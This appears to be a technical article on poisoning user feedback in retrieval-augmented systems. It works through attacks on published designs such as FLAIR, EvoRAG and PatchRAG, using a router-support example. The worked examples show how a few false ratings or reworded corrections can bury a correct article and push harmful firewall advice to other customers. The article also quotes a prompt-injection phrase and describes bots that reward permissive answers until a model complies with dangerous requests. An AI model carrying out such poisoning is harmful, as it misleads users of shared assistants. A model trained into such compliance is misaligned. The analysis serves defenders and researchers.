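# Poisoning of user feedback in retrieval-augmented generation systems that learn from ratings

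## How a retrieval system learns from its users, and what an attacker can reach

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a store of documents. The software fetches passages that look relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which generates an answer from them. Search engines, support desks and company help systems use RAG because a model on its own has no information about events after its training and sometimes generates false information.

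Some of these systems also learn from their users. A thumbs-up can move a document up the results, add an answer to the document store, or become training data for the model. This is useful because users often notice mistakes that the operator has missed, but it also gives everyone with an account a little control over what everyone else reads. In feedback poisoning, an attacker abuses that control by submitting ratings, clicks or corrections so that the system gives other users the content he wants.

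### From question to answer

A company that sells home routers might run a support assistant on its website. The assistant could retrieve text from a knowledge base of manuals, help articles and support staff's past replies to customers.

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages, and a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even when they share no words, as with "my wifi keeps dropping" and "intermittent loss of wireless connection".

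When a customer types a question, the system embeds that too and compares it with the stored passages. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a stored text $T_i$ for a question $Q$ is

$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity. The retriever picks the $k$ texts with the highest scores. Many systems fetch a longer list, say fifty, and pass it to a reranker, a slower model that looks at the question and each passage together and keeps the best few. The software pastes those few into the prompt along with the question, and the language model writes the answer.

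So the model gets perhaps five passages out of what may be millions, and a small change in the ranking can replace the evidence it uses. The score above measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true.

### What users send back, and where it goes

The router company's customers can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They can click a cited article, which the system may count as a sign that the article was useful. They can also type a correction ("the reset button is on the back, not the side") or report that the answer is wrong, with or without an explanation.

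For an attacker, thumbs ratings and written corrections differ mainly in how much information they carry. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries one bit and can only promote or demote something the system already holds or has just generated, while a correction can contain any text the attacker likes. But a reviewer can read a correction and see that it is false, whereas a dishonest thumbs-up looks like any other.

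What the feedback does depends on where the operator sends it. Suppose a customer asks about dropped connections, gets an answer and presses thumbs-up.

In the simplest design, that press changes a ranking score. The system keeps a tally $v(d)$ of thumbs-up minus thumbs-down for each passage $d$ behind an answer, and adds a bit of it to the similarity:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)+\lambda\,v(d)$$

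Let $\lambda$ be 0.01, so that each thumbs-up adds 0.01 to a passage's score. Somewhere in the knowledge base is an old staff reply that told one customer to switch off the router's firewall as a test, which is bad advice for nearly everybody else. For the question about dropped connections, this reply has a similarity of 0.72. The model receives only the top five passages, and the fifth has 0.74, so the reply is left out. One thumbs-up lifts it to 0.73, which changes nothing the user sees, but three lift it to 0.75 and put it in the top five. The attacker can't rate a passage that never comes up, but he can ask a question that retrieves it, such as "should I turn off the firewall if my connection drops?" This works because a passage's ratings count towards its score for every question. If the system kept a separate tally for each kind of question, votes on the firewall question would raise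 the passage less for other questions. FLAIR is a real system in which ratings change the choice of documents.

The system can instead treat the same press as permission to save the answer. It embeds the approved answer together with its question and stores the pair either in the knowledge base, a practice known as write-back, or in a separate feedback store, a searchable collection of past questions and their corrections. PatchRAG is one such system. When the next customer asks a similar question, the saved answer is among the five passages retrieved for her, so a wrong answer can become a source for later ones. If the system accepts written corrections, an attacker can write the source himself, provided the text passes the acceptance gate, meaning whatever checks the operator runs before storing anything.

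Some support assistants are agents that carry out tasks, such as ordering a replacement, and keep a record of how earlier tasks went. A thumbs-up marks a record as a success, and the agent copies the steps in that record when a similar task comes up. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes the memory of language models as a user-specific database, and an attacker who poisons only his own memory achieves little. If an agent pools its records across all customers, however, the poisoned ones can affect what it does for other people.

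Finally, the thumbs-up can become a training example. Preference tuning adjusts the model's weights so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating has no effect on the model until the next training run, after which the model is very slightly more likely to answer that way, possibly even on questions that nobody rated. This change is also the hardest to undo, because there is no stored record to delete. MITRE warns that the effect of poisoned training data may persist in the model after the data is no longer accessible.

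### The attacker

The basic attacker is an ordinary customer. He can ask questions, read the answers and their citations, rate them and submit corrections. He cannot edit the company's documents or the model's weights, and he cannot see the ranking scores.

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, sort attackers on RAG systems by whether they can inspect the system's internals or only its answers, and by whether they know any of its documents or training data. The weakest of their four types, the "unaware observer", has neither advantage. The router customer is probably a step above that, because the help articles are public and he can read much of what the retriever searches. But the scheme doesn't account for what makes him dangerous, which is that the system acts on his ratings.

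If each account gets one vote per answer, an attacker who runs two hundred Sybil accounts (accounts that pose as independent users) gets two hundred votes, unless the operator notices. An insider may not need votes. Zou and colleagues mention insiders as people who could plant text in a company's private knowledge base, and on a support team the insider might be the person who approves corrections. A hijacked account may have no special rights, but its honest history would give it more influence in a system that trusts long-standing users. Since June 2026, MITRE has had an entry for the theft of session cookies, the tokens that keep a person logged in, as a way to access AI services under the victim's name.

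An attacker's narrowest aim is a false answer to one chosen question, such as telling customers with dropped connections to switch off the firewall. A commercial attacker may prefer promotion, so that a particular product appears whenever someone asks for a recommendation. Attackers can also use ratings for suppression. Enough thumbs-down ratings on the correct help article push it to sixth place, and the model answers without it. Someone who only wants to hurt the company can rate answers at random, or rate every good answer badly, until the assistant is useless.

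### Two neighbouring attacks

Corpus poisoning means placing attacker-written documents in the knowledge base by any route. Arzanipour and colleagues give a formal version. The attacker adds a set of documents $\mathcal{D}_{poi}$ to the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$, which gives $\mathcal{D}'=\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_{poi}$, and the attack succeeds on a question $q^*$ if the retriever $\mathcal{R}$ returns at least one of them:

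$$\mathcal{R}(q^*;\mathcal{D}')\cap\mathcal{D}_{poi}\neq\emptyset$$

This definition covers attacks that change the documents and leave the retriever alone, so it excludes the firewall attack, which changes only the retriever's ordering. The attacker wrote no document, so $\mathcal{D}_{poi}$ is empty and nothing the retriever returns can count as a success. The two kinds of attack overlap when the system stores feedback as text. If it saves a malicious correction, the attacker has poisoned the corpus through the feedback channel.

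In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process, such as "ignore the other passages and answer as follows", hoping that the model obeys them. Feedback poisoning doesn't require instructions. The attacker can use a false statement about a firewall, or a thumbs-up, which contains no text. An attacker who puts an instruction into a correction is doing both.

### What a few planted texts can do once stored

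Nearly all the relevant measurements start with the attacker's text already in the knowledge base, so they leave out the hard part, which is getting it there. They are still useful because they show what a feedback attacker would gain if the system saved his corrections.

The standard reference is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues first posted in 2024. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, then writes texts to plant in the knowledge base. In the black-box setting, the more restricted of the two, the attacker cannot see the stored documents and can neither see nor query the retriever or the language model. Each planted text must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to pick it, and must then lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues build each text from two pieces. The first is the question itself, word for word, which makes the text similar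 to the question. The second is a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, such as one saying that Tim Cook left Apple to become chief executive of OpenAI. They ask GPT-4 to write this passage, check that a model given only the passage produces the false answer, and try again if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

They tested 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections and planted five texts per question. On the Natural Questions collection, which has a knowledge base of 2,681,468 clean Wikipedia texts, a system using PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in the black-box setting. Before the attack, it had answered 70% of them correctly. The 97% figure counts every output that contained the false answer, and the researchers got 98% when they judged the outputs themselves. Letting the attacker inspect the retriever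 did not raise the success rate on that collection with PaLM 2.

They also tried variants, including each half of the text on its own. These are the shares of questions that got the attacker's answer, again with five texts per question:

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question plus false passage (PoisonedRAG, black-box) | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| False passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
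| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |

The formal definition above can count poisoning as successful even when it has almost no effect on the answer. The texts in the row for the question alone, for example, were retrieved every time but almost never changed the answer. On HotpotQA, the false passage was already similar enough to the question to be retrieved without the question added to it.

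A feedback store could make the attacker's job easier than this. If the store files each correction under the question it corrects, the attacker doesn't need the half of the text that gets it retrieved and only has to write something persuasive.

The 97% comes from a test in which the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so nearly all the passages that reached the model were planted, with little true text alongside them. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that an attacker will rarely be able to plant so many, and reran the attack with one planted text per question. On Natural Questions, the black-box version of the attack succeeded in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on the language model.

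Their own attack, CorruptRAG, does better, also with a single text. The text again opens with the question, then gives the correct answer, calls it an error found in many outdated sources, and claims that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. The true passages are still there, but the model now has a reason to discount them. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as fluent false knowledge, so that it also affects related questions. Across three collections and four models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, the two versions succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases.

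CorruptRAG is arguably the better baseline for feedback poisoning, since it plants only one text, as does a customer who gets one correction accepted. The attacker must know the correct answer, but a customer can ask the assistant for it. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to screen for planted instructions, it caught 95% of the prompt injections but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. An operator who screens corrections for suspicious commands would therefore miss most CorruptRAG texts.

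In both papers, the researchers put the texts into the knowledge base themselves, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an acceptance gate or a human reviewer would stop a text from getting in. The language models they tested also date from 2023 and 2024. Today's models are much stronger, but it isn't obvious whether the attacks would succeed more or less often against them. A better model may spot an implausible passage more often, or it may follow the supplied passages more faithfully.

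### Feedback as a recognised threat

Security researchers have begun to identify the feedback channel as a distinct target. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats to deployed applications into fourteen categories and lists "feedback API manipulation" under live data poisoning, alongside planting documents and tampering with performance data. In its example, an AI travel agent learns from ratings which flight providers people like. An attacker's botnet gives five stars whenever the agent picks an expensive scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one, until the agent prefers the scam. A second entry, "feedback gaming", covers automated accounts that reward a model for permissive answers and punish it for refusing, so that it later complies with a dangerous request. Both cases are hypothetical, and the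 paper, which argues for monitoring, reports no experiment. It is evidence that specialists take the threat seriously, but it does not establish how many ratings such an attack would need.

The official lists of AI risks cover parts of feedback poisoning under separate entries. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, has expanded the mappings between its Top 10 for LLM applications and other frameworks, including those of MITRE and NIST, the US standards institute. The 2026 list ranks data and model poisoning fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined data poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. This definition covers ratings that train the model and corrections that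 the system embeds and stores, but hardly covers a vote that only reorders passages. MITRE's entry on training data poisoning explicitly includes the manipulation of "feedback and data-collection processes", and MITRE has separate entries for RAG poisoning and for poisoning an agent's memory. A vote that reorders passages does not fit any of these well either, unless the ranker counts as a model in training. MITRE marks training data poisoning as "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in practice, and the RAG and memory entries as "demonstrated". These labels apply to each technique as a whole, so they are not evidence that anyone has yet poisoned a live RAG system through its ratings.

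## Ratings that change which documents are retrieved

In the router assistant's simplest design, a thumbs-up raised a passage's ranking for every question. Microsoft uses a more careful version in Copilot DECO, an internal assistant for its software engineers that searches troubleshooting guides, past incidents and code. A component called FLAIR uses the engineers' star ratings to change what DECO retrieves. *FLAIR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in enough detail to work out what a dishonest rating would do. The paper doesn't test any attacks, so what follows about attacks on FLAIR is inferred from its published rules. *DMA* (2025) describes another design that connects human feedback to the control of retrieval.

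### How FLAIR stores a rating

FLAIR stores feedback as triplets $(q,d,s)$, where $q$ is a past question, $d$ is a document, and $s$ is a signal from −1 to +1 for how useful $d$ was in answering $q$. Engineers rate whole answers, but DECO's language model lists its references under each answer, so FLAIR can attach the rating to the documents cited in the conversation. A one-star rating of an answer with three references presumably counts against all three, even if only one was bad.

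The triplet includes the question, so a rating mostly affects similar questions. Suppose one engineer's good rating links document C to a question, and another's bad rating links document B to a slightly different question. When a colleague asks something close to both, the good rating raises C in the search ranking and the bad rating lowers B. The model then receives A and C, where plain similarity search would have given it A and B. The embeddings stay the same because FLAIR only adds the triplets to the search index as extra data.

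A background job periodically collects new ratings and keeps the most recent $K$ for each document. Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 6 for the copilot covering Azure SQL DB, a database service, and to 18 for the one covering Microsoft Fabric, a data platform.

Real ratings are rare, so FLAIR also makes synthetic ones. A language model writes questions that each passage answers (five per passage in the evaluation), and each question becomes a triplet with a signal of +1. These synthetic signals apply only to their own passage, whereas an engineer's rating applies to the whole document.

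### From ratings to a ranking

When a new question arrives, FLAIR runs several kinds of search, pools the passages they find, and gives each passage two scores. One measures relevance. FLAIR ranks the pool by several measures, such as the wording of the title or the embedding of the content, and adds up

$$\mathrm{rrf}(d)=\sum_{f}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}_f(d)}$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_f(d)$ is the passage's place in list $f$. First place in a list is worth 1/61 and tenth place 1/70, so a passage does best by ranking well in many lists.

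The other score is the vote. FLAIR compares the new question $u$ with every question $q_i$ stored under the passage:

$$\mathrm{vscore}(u,q_i)=\frac{1}{2-\cos(u,q_i)}$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and identical questions get a vscore of 1. FLAIR ignores stored questions whose vscore is below a threshold $T$. If $R$ is the set of triplets that remain, the vote is

$$\mathrm{vote}(d)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\mathrm{vscore}(u,q_i)\,s_i$$

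and a passage with no relevant triplets gets a vote of 0. (The full formula also counts matches with a rewritten version of the question, which DECO supplies.) At $T=0.75$, a stored question counts if its cosine similarity to the new one is at least 0.67. At $T=0.95$, it has to be about 0.95.

The vote is an average, unlike the running tally in the router example, so a hundred five-star ratings under one question give a document the same vote as a single five-star rating. If nobody else has rated the document, an attacker's first rating already has full effect, and he gains nothing by repeating it.

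FLAIR then drops every passage with a negative vote, however relevant, and sorts the rest by vote, using relevance only to order passages whose votes are equal. Any passage with a positive vote therefore outranks any unrated one. FLAIR also limits how many passages with the same vote can stay, and if too few survive, it searches again more widely. These rules give the feedback signals more power than the paper's introduction suggests when it describes them as influencing the ranking without determining the final selection. Relevance mainly decides which passages enter the pool, though ratings can also help a passage enter, because some search strategies look through the stored questions and bring in the documents attached to them.

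### Swapping a true document for a misleading one

Suppose the router company adopts these rules, with $T=0.75$ and $K=6$, and counts five stars as +1 and one star as −1. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The right source for "my connection keeps dropping" is an article about updating the router's firmware. An honest customer gave five stars to an answer that cited this article. The customer had asked a similar question, with a vscore of 0.90, so the article's vote is 0.90. The old staff reply about switching off the firewall is also in the pool, but it has no relevant ratings, so its vote is 0.

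The attacker asks the target question word for word, gets an answer citing the firmware article, and gives it one star. His question is identical to the one he wants to corrupt, so his rating has a weight of 1, and the article's vote becomes

$$\frac{0.90-1}{2}=-0.05$$

FLAIR now removes the article. He then asks whether to turn off the firewall when the connection drops. This question brings up the staff reply, and he gives that answer five stars. If the cosine similarity between his question and the target is 0.80, the rating counts for 1/1.2, or 0.83. The reply moves ahead of every unrated passage, so after two ratings from one account, the next customer with a dropped connection gets the firewall advice.

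Synthetic signals make the removal harder. Let three of the invented questions for the firmware passage match the target, each with a vscore of 0.85:

| False one-star ratings | Vote without synthetic signals | Vote with three matching synthetic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1 | −0.05 (removed) | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.37 (removed) | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.53 (removed) | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.62 (removed) | −0.07 (removed) |

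The attacker now needs four ratings instead of one. Synthetic signals are always positive, so they can't count against a document that the attacker promotes. At best, they give the honest passages high votes too, so that the firewall reply shares the top places with them.

Trimming to the latest six ratings also helps the attacker. Six one-star ratings on the firmware article, under any questions that retrieve it, delete all the earlier ratings from honest customers. A smaller $K$ would limit the damage in one respect. If $K$ were 4 and all five synthetic questions matched at 0.85, four one-star ratings could never make the vote negative, but four honest complaints about a document that really was wrong couldn't remove it either.

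Once FLAIR removes the article for this question, answers to the question stop citing it, so customers who ask the question can't rate the article back up. Positive ratings under similar questions that still retrieve the article could restore it. Otherwise, it stays removed until six newer ratings, perhaps about other problems, displace the false one. How long that takes depends on how often people leave ratings.

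### Why sparse ratings matter

Users rarely give feedback. Zhang and colleagues found it on only 2.4% of queries in the Azure SQL DB copilot and 4.4% in the Fabric one. Beside these percentages they list 1,200 and 3,285, which are probably the query counts. If so, about 29 and 145 queries were rated. Their later tests use 71 and 283 rated queries, apparently from a larger log. Either way, each copilot has at most a few hundred ratings.

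*DECO* (Zhu, Demarne and colleagues, 2024) reports that the copilots in Microsoft's Azure Data organisation had over 500 monthly users and about 1,500 sessions a month, but only several hundred ratings in all. A typical copilot's index holds between 5,000 and 50,000 passages from troubleshooting guides alone. Most documents therefore have no ratings from questions similar to a given one, and the first person to rate a document determines the vote. If the Azure SQL DB copilot had 29 rated queries, an attacker who added 20 would have supplied 41% of the total.

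The scarcity also helps the operator, because one person could quickly read 29 ratings. This would be much harder on a public service with a million users, where 2.4% of queries might still mean thousands of ratings a day. Even there, most of the ratings would probably concern popular questions, and an attacker could choose an obscure one with few ratings.

### How strongly honest ratings moved the results

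Zhang and colleagues tested FLAIR with 6,000 simulated queries, in 200 rounds of 30. In each round, 20 queries repeated earlier ones. A language model had written each query from a particular document, so the researchers knew which document the system should find. They gave five stars when it did and one star when it didn't. This is how often the right document was among the top three:

| Signals in use | Repeated queries | New queries |
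|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 40% |
| Synthetic only | 58% | 60% |
| Ratings only ($T=0.75$) | 73% | 40% |
| Both | 79% | 60% |

Ratings alone had a large effect on repeated queries and almost none on new ones. An attacker should therefore expect strong control over the questions they target and their close variants, but little over other questions.

The researchers also replayed real queries from the two copilots that engineers had given one or two stars (48 for Azure SQL DB and 180 for Fabric), this time with the ratings switched on. FLAIR now retrieved almost none of the documents it had retrieved before. This was intended, since those documents had led to bad answers. But a demotion attack would aim for the same result, and nothing in the triplet distinguishes a malicious one-star rating from an honest one. The test left out the synthetic signals, so it doesn't show how much they would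 have reduced the effect.

Good ratings had about as large an effect. For queries that DECO had once answered well, recall in the top three results (the share of the right documents that appeared there) rose from 0.62 to 1.00 for Azure SQL DB and from 0.56 to 0.99 for Fabric. The benefit carried over to unrated queries that resembled a highly rated one, so the effect of a false rating would probably carry over too. How far it spreads depends on the threshold $T$. Results for unrelated queries stayed close to the default when $T$ was between 0.75 and 0.95 but drifted away from it when $T$ was between 0.45 and 0.65. An operator who lowers $T$ to get more use out of scarce ratings therefore also lets false ratings affect more queries.

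### What stands in an attacker's way

An attacker's main obstacle at Microsoft is getting access to a copilot. Zhu and colleagues explain that users sign in with a company account and that membership of staff groups controls access to each copilot, so an attacker would have to be an employee or have an employee's login. A public support assistant that copied FLAIR would not have this protection.

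Once an attacker has access, the ranking rules do little to limit him. The triplet does not record who gave the rating, so six ratings from one account look the same as six from different engineers. Limiting each rater's influence would require that information, but DECO stores conversations without explicitly linking them to users. This helps protect privacy, but it would make it harder to identify someone who had repeatedly rated the firewall article.

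Checking ratings automatically is also hard. Zhu and colleagues had a language model rate 54 of DECO's answers and compared its ratings with those of human users. The correlation was only 0.35. Many answers that experts judged wrong looked plausible to non-experts. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so agreement may well be better now. But in a technical field, an automatic check can fail to distinguish an honest expert's one-star rating from an attacker's.

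False ratings in DECO could also mislead its developers, who use highly rated answers as a standard when they change the software. They expect new versions to give similar answers, and they test retrieval against the documents cited in answers with four or five stars. One of their comparisons of retrieval methods used 65 questions, of which 28 came from highly rated conversations. A few false five-star ratings could therefore lead the developers to prefer a retrieval method because it finds the wrong document.

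### Search engines that learn from clicks

Few people rate answers, but nearly everyone clicks on something. Microsoft says that user clicks have driven the improvement of search engines since the early 2000s. Researchers have also directly studied attacks on systems that learn from clicks, which nobody did in the FLAIR work. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) presented *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* as the first study of the subject. It is older work on ranking in general and involves no language model.

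In online learning to rank, the system has $L$ items and shows each user a list of $K$ of them. It records the clicks, updates its estimate of how attractive each item is, and shows the next user a better list. A missing click is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the item or never looked at it. Click models describe this. In the position-based model, the probability of a click on item $a$ in position $k$ is

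$$\chi(k)\,\alpha(a)$$

where $\chi(k)$ is the chance that the user looks at that position and $\alpha(a)$ is the item's attractiveness. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops, so each list gets at most one click.

The attacker wants a target item at the top of the list. Wang and colleagues call an attack efficient if, over $T$ rounds, the target is on top in all but $o(T)$ of them and the attacker alters only $o(T)$ clicks. Here $T$ is the number of rounds, not FLAIR's threshold, and $o(T)$ is a number that becomes a negligible fraction of $T$ as $T$ grows. The altered clicks must also be possible under the click model. The cascade model, for example, allows at most one click per round, so reporting two would reveal the attack.

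This complicates the attack. Against simpler learning systems, attackers usually erase the rewards of the target's rivals, but in the cascade model this can also hurt the target. Suppose a user clicks a rival in second place and stops, while the target is in fourth. If the attacker erases that click, the record looks as if the user read the whole list and rejected everything, including the target.

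Their solution, attack-then-quit, is blunt. For the first $T_1$ rounds, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears and no click on anything else. Then he stops. It works on two ranking algorithms, BatchRank and TopRank, because both sort items into better and worse groups once they have enough evidence, and afterwards keep the better group on top. For BatchRank, Wang and colleagues proved that

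$$T_1=16L\log T$$

rounds are enough, at a cost of at most $KT_1$ altered clicks. With 50 items, five places and 100,000 rounds, that comes to about 9,200 rounds of tampering, or 9% of the total. With ten million rounds it is about 12,900, or 0.13%. The bound for TopRank also grows with the logarithm of $T$, though it holds only with high probability.

In simulations with 50 items and five list positions, the target was on top in almost every round, and the attacker did no further tampering after the initial burst. Wang and colleagues also tested an attack that changes the list the user sees, as a malicious browser extension might. This attack works on a wider range of rankers, but under the position-based model it needed around 60,000 rounds to get BatchRank to promote the target.

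However, the attacker in this theory is far stronger than a customer with an account, because he can change every user's clicks for a while. Wang and colleagues compare click poisoning to click farms, but a click farm that sells fake clicks can only add them to the target. It can't erase the clicks that honest users give to the target's rivals. The bound on how many clicks the attacker must change therefore doesn't apply to someone with two hundred Sybil accounts, who would probably need either many more clicks or a new or obscure topic where few honest users are clicking.

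Timing matters in both settings. BatchRank and TopRank turn early evidence into a lasting order, so an attacker can stop after a short burst of false feedback. FLAIR's trimming eventually removes a false rating if enough people keep rating the document.

### Passing a rating back to single facts

FLAIR can attribute a good or bad rating only to whole documents. *EvoRAG* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes the rating of an answer back to individual facts. It stores knowledge in a graph where each fact links two things by a relation, such as "Bob works at Zelo". To answer "Where does Eva's brother work?", the system retrieves paths, which are chains of facts like "Eva has a brother, Bob" followed by "Bob works at Zelo". In the paper's example, this path is out of date because Zelo closed in 2020. The correct path is longer and leads through Bob's team to Google.

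Every fact $t$ has a contribution score $S_c(t)$, which feedback changes and all users share. The system combines it with the fact's similarity to the current question, $S_r(t)$:

$$P(t)=(1-\alpha)\,S_r(t)+\alpha\,S_c(t)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is also learned from feedback. Paths made of facts with high $P(t)$ are more likely to reach the model.

EvoRAG converts a rating into these scores in two steps, because a fact can be helpful in one path and misleading in another. First, a language model receives the question, the answer, the retrieved paths and the rating, and gives each path a utility $U$ between −1 and 1. Paths that support an answer rated as right get a positive utility, and paths that may have misled the model into an answer rated as wrong get a negative one. EvoRAG blocks the update if the path did not contribute to the answer or if it contradicts the answer.

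EvoRAG then divides each path's result among its facts. For a path $L_i$ with $|L_i|$ facts it computes

$$V_i=\frac{P(L_i)}{|L_i|}\Big(U(L_i)-\sum_j P(L_j)\,U(L_j)\Big)$$

where $P(L_i)$ is the path's share of the total priority. The sum is the average utility, so a path gains only by beating the other paths. A fact's score goes up if the $V_i$ of the paths it belongs to add up to more than zero, and down if they add up to less.

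Now suppose an attacker gives five stars to the wrong answer, "Zelo". To take illustrative numbers, let the two paths have equal priority, and let the judge give 0.8 to the Zelo path and 0 to the Google path, which contradicts the answer. The average utility is 0.4. The Zelo path has two facts, so its $V$ is 0.5/2 × 0.4, or 0.10. The Google path has three, so its $V$ is 0.5/3 × (−0.4), or −0.067. "Bob works at Zelo" rises, and the two facts that lead from Bob to Google fall, although nobody rated an answer that used them. (The exact changes also depend on each fact's current priority.)

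The two checks don't catch this because they compare the path with the answer, and the answer "Zelo" did come from the Zelo path. They can stop the judge from crediting an irrelevant path, but the judge relies on the rating to determine whether the answer was right.

A false rating can also spread further in EvoRAG than in FLAIR, because a fact's contribution score is the same for every question. Raising the Zelo fact's score raises it for anyone who asks about Bob. When all the facts along a path score more than one standard deviation above the mean, EvoRAG may also add a shortcut, a new relation that joins the two ends directly. With enough false praise, an attacker might get EvoRAG to add a wrong fact to the graph, though Fu and colleagues expect later feedback to suppress harmful shortcuts.

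Most of the feedback in the experiments came from a language model that knew the correct answers and scored each response from 1 to 5. Its scores agreed with the truth about 93% of the time; an automatic judge without the answers would probably agree less often. The researchers also tried scores based on word overlap with the correct answer, and the average ratings of ten PhD students. Accuracy differed by an average of 0.75% between the three kinds of feedback. No test used raw ratings from single anonymous users, and averaging ten people's ratings limits the influence of one dishonest rater.

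Fu and colleagues tested noisy feedback by flipping a random 10% or 20% of the scores other than neutral 3s, so that good answers got bad scores and bad answers got good ones. Accuracy fell by 1.15% with 10% flipped and by 2.43% with 20%. In a larger test with 5,000 queries, each additional 10% of wrong feedback lowered accuracy by less than 1%. They attribute this to scores building up over many queries, which averages out occasional errors.

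That is reassuring about careless users, whose errors are random, but an attacker can aim all his false ratings at one fact. If a system has 1,000 honest ratings, ten of which affect its answer about Bob's employer, an attacker who adds 15 false ratings on that fact corrupts only 1.5% of all the feedback. But he supplies 60% of the feedback on Bob's employer, and changing that one answer would barely affect average accuracy on a test of hundreds of questions.

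## Corrections and approved answers that become stored content

The attacker could spread the firewall advice through FLAIR only because an old staff reply already contained it. If a system saves what its users write, he can submit the advice himself as a correction. If it saves approved answers, he can get one of the assistant's own answers stored by giving it a thumbs-up.

### How PatchRAG stores and finds a correction

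Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe PatchRAG, a deliberately simple system that uses corrections without retraining anything. It stores each one as a triple

$$f_i=(q_i,a_i,c_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the question that went wrong, $a_i$ is the corrected answer and $c_i$ is the evidence for it. When a new question $q$ arrives, every stored correction gets a score:

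$$S_i(q)=\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(q,q_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}(q,c_i)$$

Here sim is cosine similarity. The first term raises the score of corrections to questions with the same meaning, even if they share few words with the evidence. The second raises the score of corrections whose evidence is on the right topic. Bang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the two terms count equally. PatchRAG puts the questions and answers of the five best matches at the top of the prompt, followed by ordinary context passages, and instructs the model to answer from both.

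The corrected answer $a_i$ does not appear in the formula, so if two people correct the same question with the same evidence, their corrections get the same score even if one is true and the other false.

Suppose the router company adopts PatchRAG. An honest customer whose wifi cut out every evening has submitted a correction that recommends a firmware update. The attacker submits one that recommends switching off the firewall, and he words his question almost exactly like the one he is targeting, "my connection keeps dropping". With illustrative similarities:

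| Correction | Similarity of question | Similarity of evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (firewall) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Honest (firmware) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

The false correction ranks first because its question is closer to the target. The honest one will usually be in the prompt as well, since there is room for five. To push it out, the attacker can submit five slightly reworded versions of his correction, each scoring above 0.825. If he also writes the evidence, he can raise the second term too by opening the evidence with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. The score does not depend on who submitted a correction or how many people agree with it.

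A stored correction can also be retrieved for questions it doesn't answer. Bang and colleagues give the example of "What do you practice in a dojo?", for which PatchRAG retrieved five stored pairs loosely related to karate, including one about when the Soviet Union made karate legal again. An attacker's correction may therefore be among the nearest five for almost any question on a topic with few stored corrections.

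### Why fast correction is also fast poisoning

Bang and colleagues call the delay between a piece of feedback and the resulting change in behaviour the correction lag. They measure it as the time until the system can use the feedback to answer new questions. A system that learns by retraining can't use a correction until training finishes. When the researchers tried to shorten the wait for one such method, RAFT, by cutting its training to as little as 5% of the usual steps, its accuracy fell sharply. PatchRAG can use a correction as soon as it has embedded it and added it to the store.

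It also made better use of the corrections. On Natural Questions, its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 49.8%, while RAFT's rose from 36.4% to 41.9%. The "expert" corrections in this test came from GPT-4, which paraphrased each test question and answered the paraphrase from the supporting evidence. The gain therefore shows that a correction to one wording of a question can improve answers to another. Across three question collections, the average gain was almost 10 percentage points with two neural encoders but only 1.3 with BM25, which matches keywords. A false correction would presumably spread in the same way, affecting more wordings of the target question under a neural retriever than under a keyword one.

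PatchRAG handles true and false corrections the same way, so it adopts both immediately. The firewall advice could reach a customer seconds after the attacker submits it. With slow retraining, someone at least has a chance to notice the bad example first. An operator could get the same chance with PatchRAG by holding corrections in a queue, but would lose the speed that is its main attraction. That speed also helps with repairs, because deleting a bad correction takes effect immediately.

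### What happened when the corrections were wrong

Bang and colleagues also tested PatchRAG with bad corrections. In all but the first row of this table, the software retrieved the evidence for each correction automatically. The figures are the percentage of answers that matched exactly, except for HotpotQA, where they are F1 scores, which give credit for partial matches.

| State of the feedback store | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
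|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expert corrections | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| All answers correct | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| 25% of answers corrupted | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| 50% corrupted | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| 75% corrupted | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| A correct and an incorrect correction for each question | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |
| Answers left blank | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |

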